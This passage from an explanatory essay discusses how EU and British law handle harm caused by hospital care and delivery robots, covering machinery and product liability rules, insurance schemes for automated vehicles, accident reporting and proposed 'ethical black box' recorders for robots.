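Representatives of the affected groups then discuss the arrangement with experts and adjust it until nobody has to accept an unpalatable compromise. This standard is demanding, and the groups might never agree. Porter and colleagues also warn that powerful participants could dominate the discussion, and they leave open how to measure psychological harm and how much of it is tolerable. But a hospital that went through this process would at least notice that its robots had moved the risk from porters to patients.

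### What the law requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, replaces a directive from 2006 and applies from 20 January 2027. It has special provisions for machines with "self-evolving behaviour":

- The manufacturer must assess the hazards that it can foresee arising as the machine's behaviour evolves.
- The machine must not act outside its defined task and area of movement.
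- People must be able to correct the machine at all times.
- An outside body must assess any self-evolving system that uses machine learning to perform a safety function.

The regulation also requires designers to consider the psychological stress that working with a machine can cause. It is less clear whether "self-evolving" covers a network whose weights were frozen after it was trained in the factory. If it doesn't, many learned safety functions could be exempt from the outside assessment.

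The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI systems, such as keeping records and providing for human oversight, but most of these have not started. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for certain listed uses, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules. The postponement doesn't apply to the Machinery Regulation.

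The Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, determines when a manufacturer has to pay for harm. Member states must apply it to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient will have to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Software counts as a product, and courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale. If technical complexity makes the defect or the cause excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it when the patient shows that it is likely.

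The directive covers psychological harm only if it is medically recognised. If a robot sends a resident's family a picture of her undressed, she might therefore get no compensation under the directive for her embarrassment, although she could have a claim under privacy law.

More generally, a robot can hurt a patient without being defective, because it may still be as safe as people are entitled to expect. The manufacturer then doesn't have to pay under the directive, and the patient has to show that the hospital or somebody else was at fault. So when other people accept a residual risk on a patient's behalf, she may not be compensated for the resulting harm.

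In Great Britain, a 2018 law requires the insurer of an automated vehicle to compensate the victim first if the vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever is liable. The victim doesn't have to prove a defect. A 2024 law makes a company answerable to the regulator for how its authorised vehicles drive, and protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for most driving offences while the car drives itself. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

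British patients hurt by a delivery robot don't have this protection. They would have to rely on ordinary negligence law or on the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which covers "goods" and may not cover software supplied separately. A similar insurance scheme for care and delivery robots would be simpler for the people they injure, but it would raise the cost of every robot, including the safest.

### Learning from accidents

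Since December 2024, manufacturers of consumer products in the EU have had to report serious accidents to the authorities through an online portal. Such reports help regulators decide when to order a recall, but they depend on what the company discloses. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty in the United States for submitting incomplete reports about the pedestrian its taxi had dragged.

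Investigators can rely less on the company's account if the robot keeps its own record. In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box", the robot equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft standard for one. The box securely records what the robot's sensors detect, what its motors do and what its control software decides, so that investigators can study near misses as well as accidents.

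If the delivery robot hit a wheelchair, the record could show whether the scanner had detected the footrest. If the scanner had missed it, the engineers would know that the weakest part of their assurance case had failed, and the hospital could take the robots off the wards until the engineers fixed the problem. If the scanner had detected the footrest, the engineers would examine the brakes.

Charisi and colleagues also want the box to record the internal states of a robot's ethical governor, which they argue would let investigators discover exactly why the robot made a wrong decision. That is plausible for a governor with written rules, but a recording of a large neural network might let investigators reproduce the mistake without explaining it. Charisi and colleagues also want a single, mandatory standard for driverless cars, since investigators would otherwise have to interpret a different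 kind of record for each manufacturer.

The Machinery Regulation has a similar but narrower requirement. Software-based safety systems in self-evolving machines must record data about their safety decisions and keep it for a year. This data is for authorities checking whether the machine complies with the regulation, not for people the machine injures. An injured person may have to ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose its evidence. If the manufacturer refuses to comply with the order, the court will presume under the new Product Liability Directive that the robot was defective.

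*Robot Accident Investigation*, the 2020 paper that pointed out that ISO 13482 omits ethical hazards, proposed testing the black box in staged accidents, with volunteers as witnesses and investigators. Such trials can show whether the box records the right data and whether people can interpret it, but not whether a company facing a lawsuit would hand the data over promptly. A black box in someone's home would also record a great deal of private life even when nothing goes wrong, so the manufacturer would have to decide how long to keep the data and who may see it.
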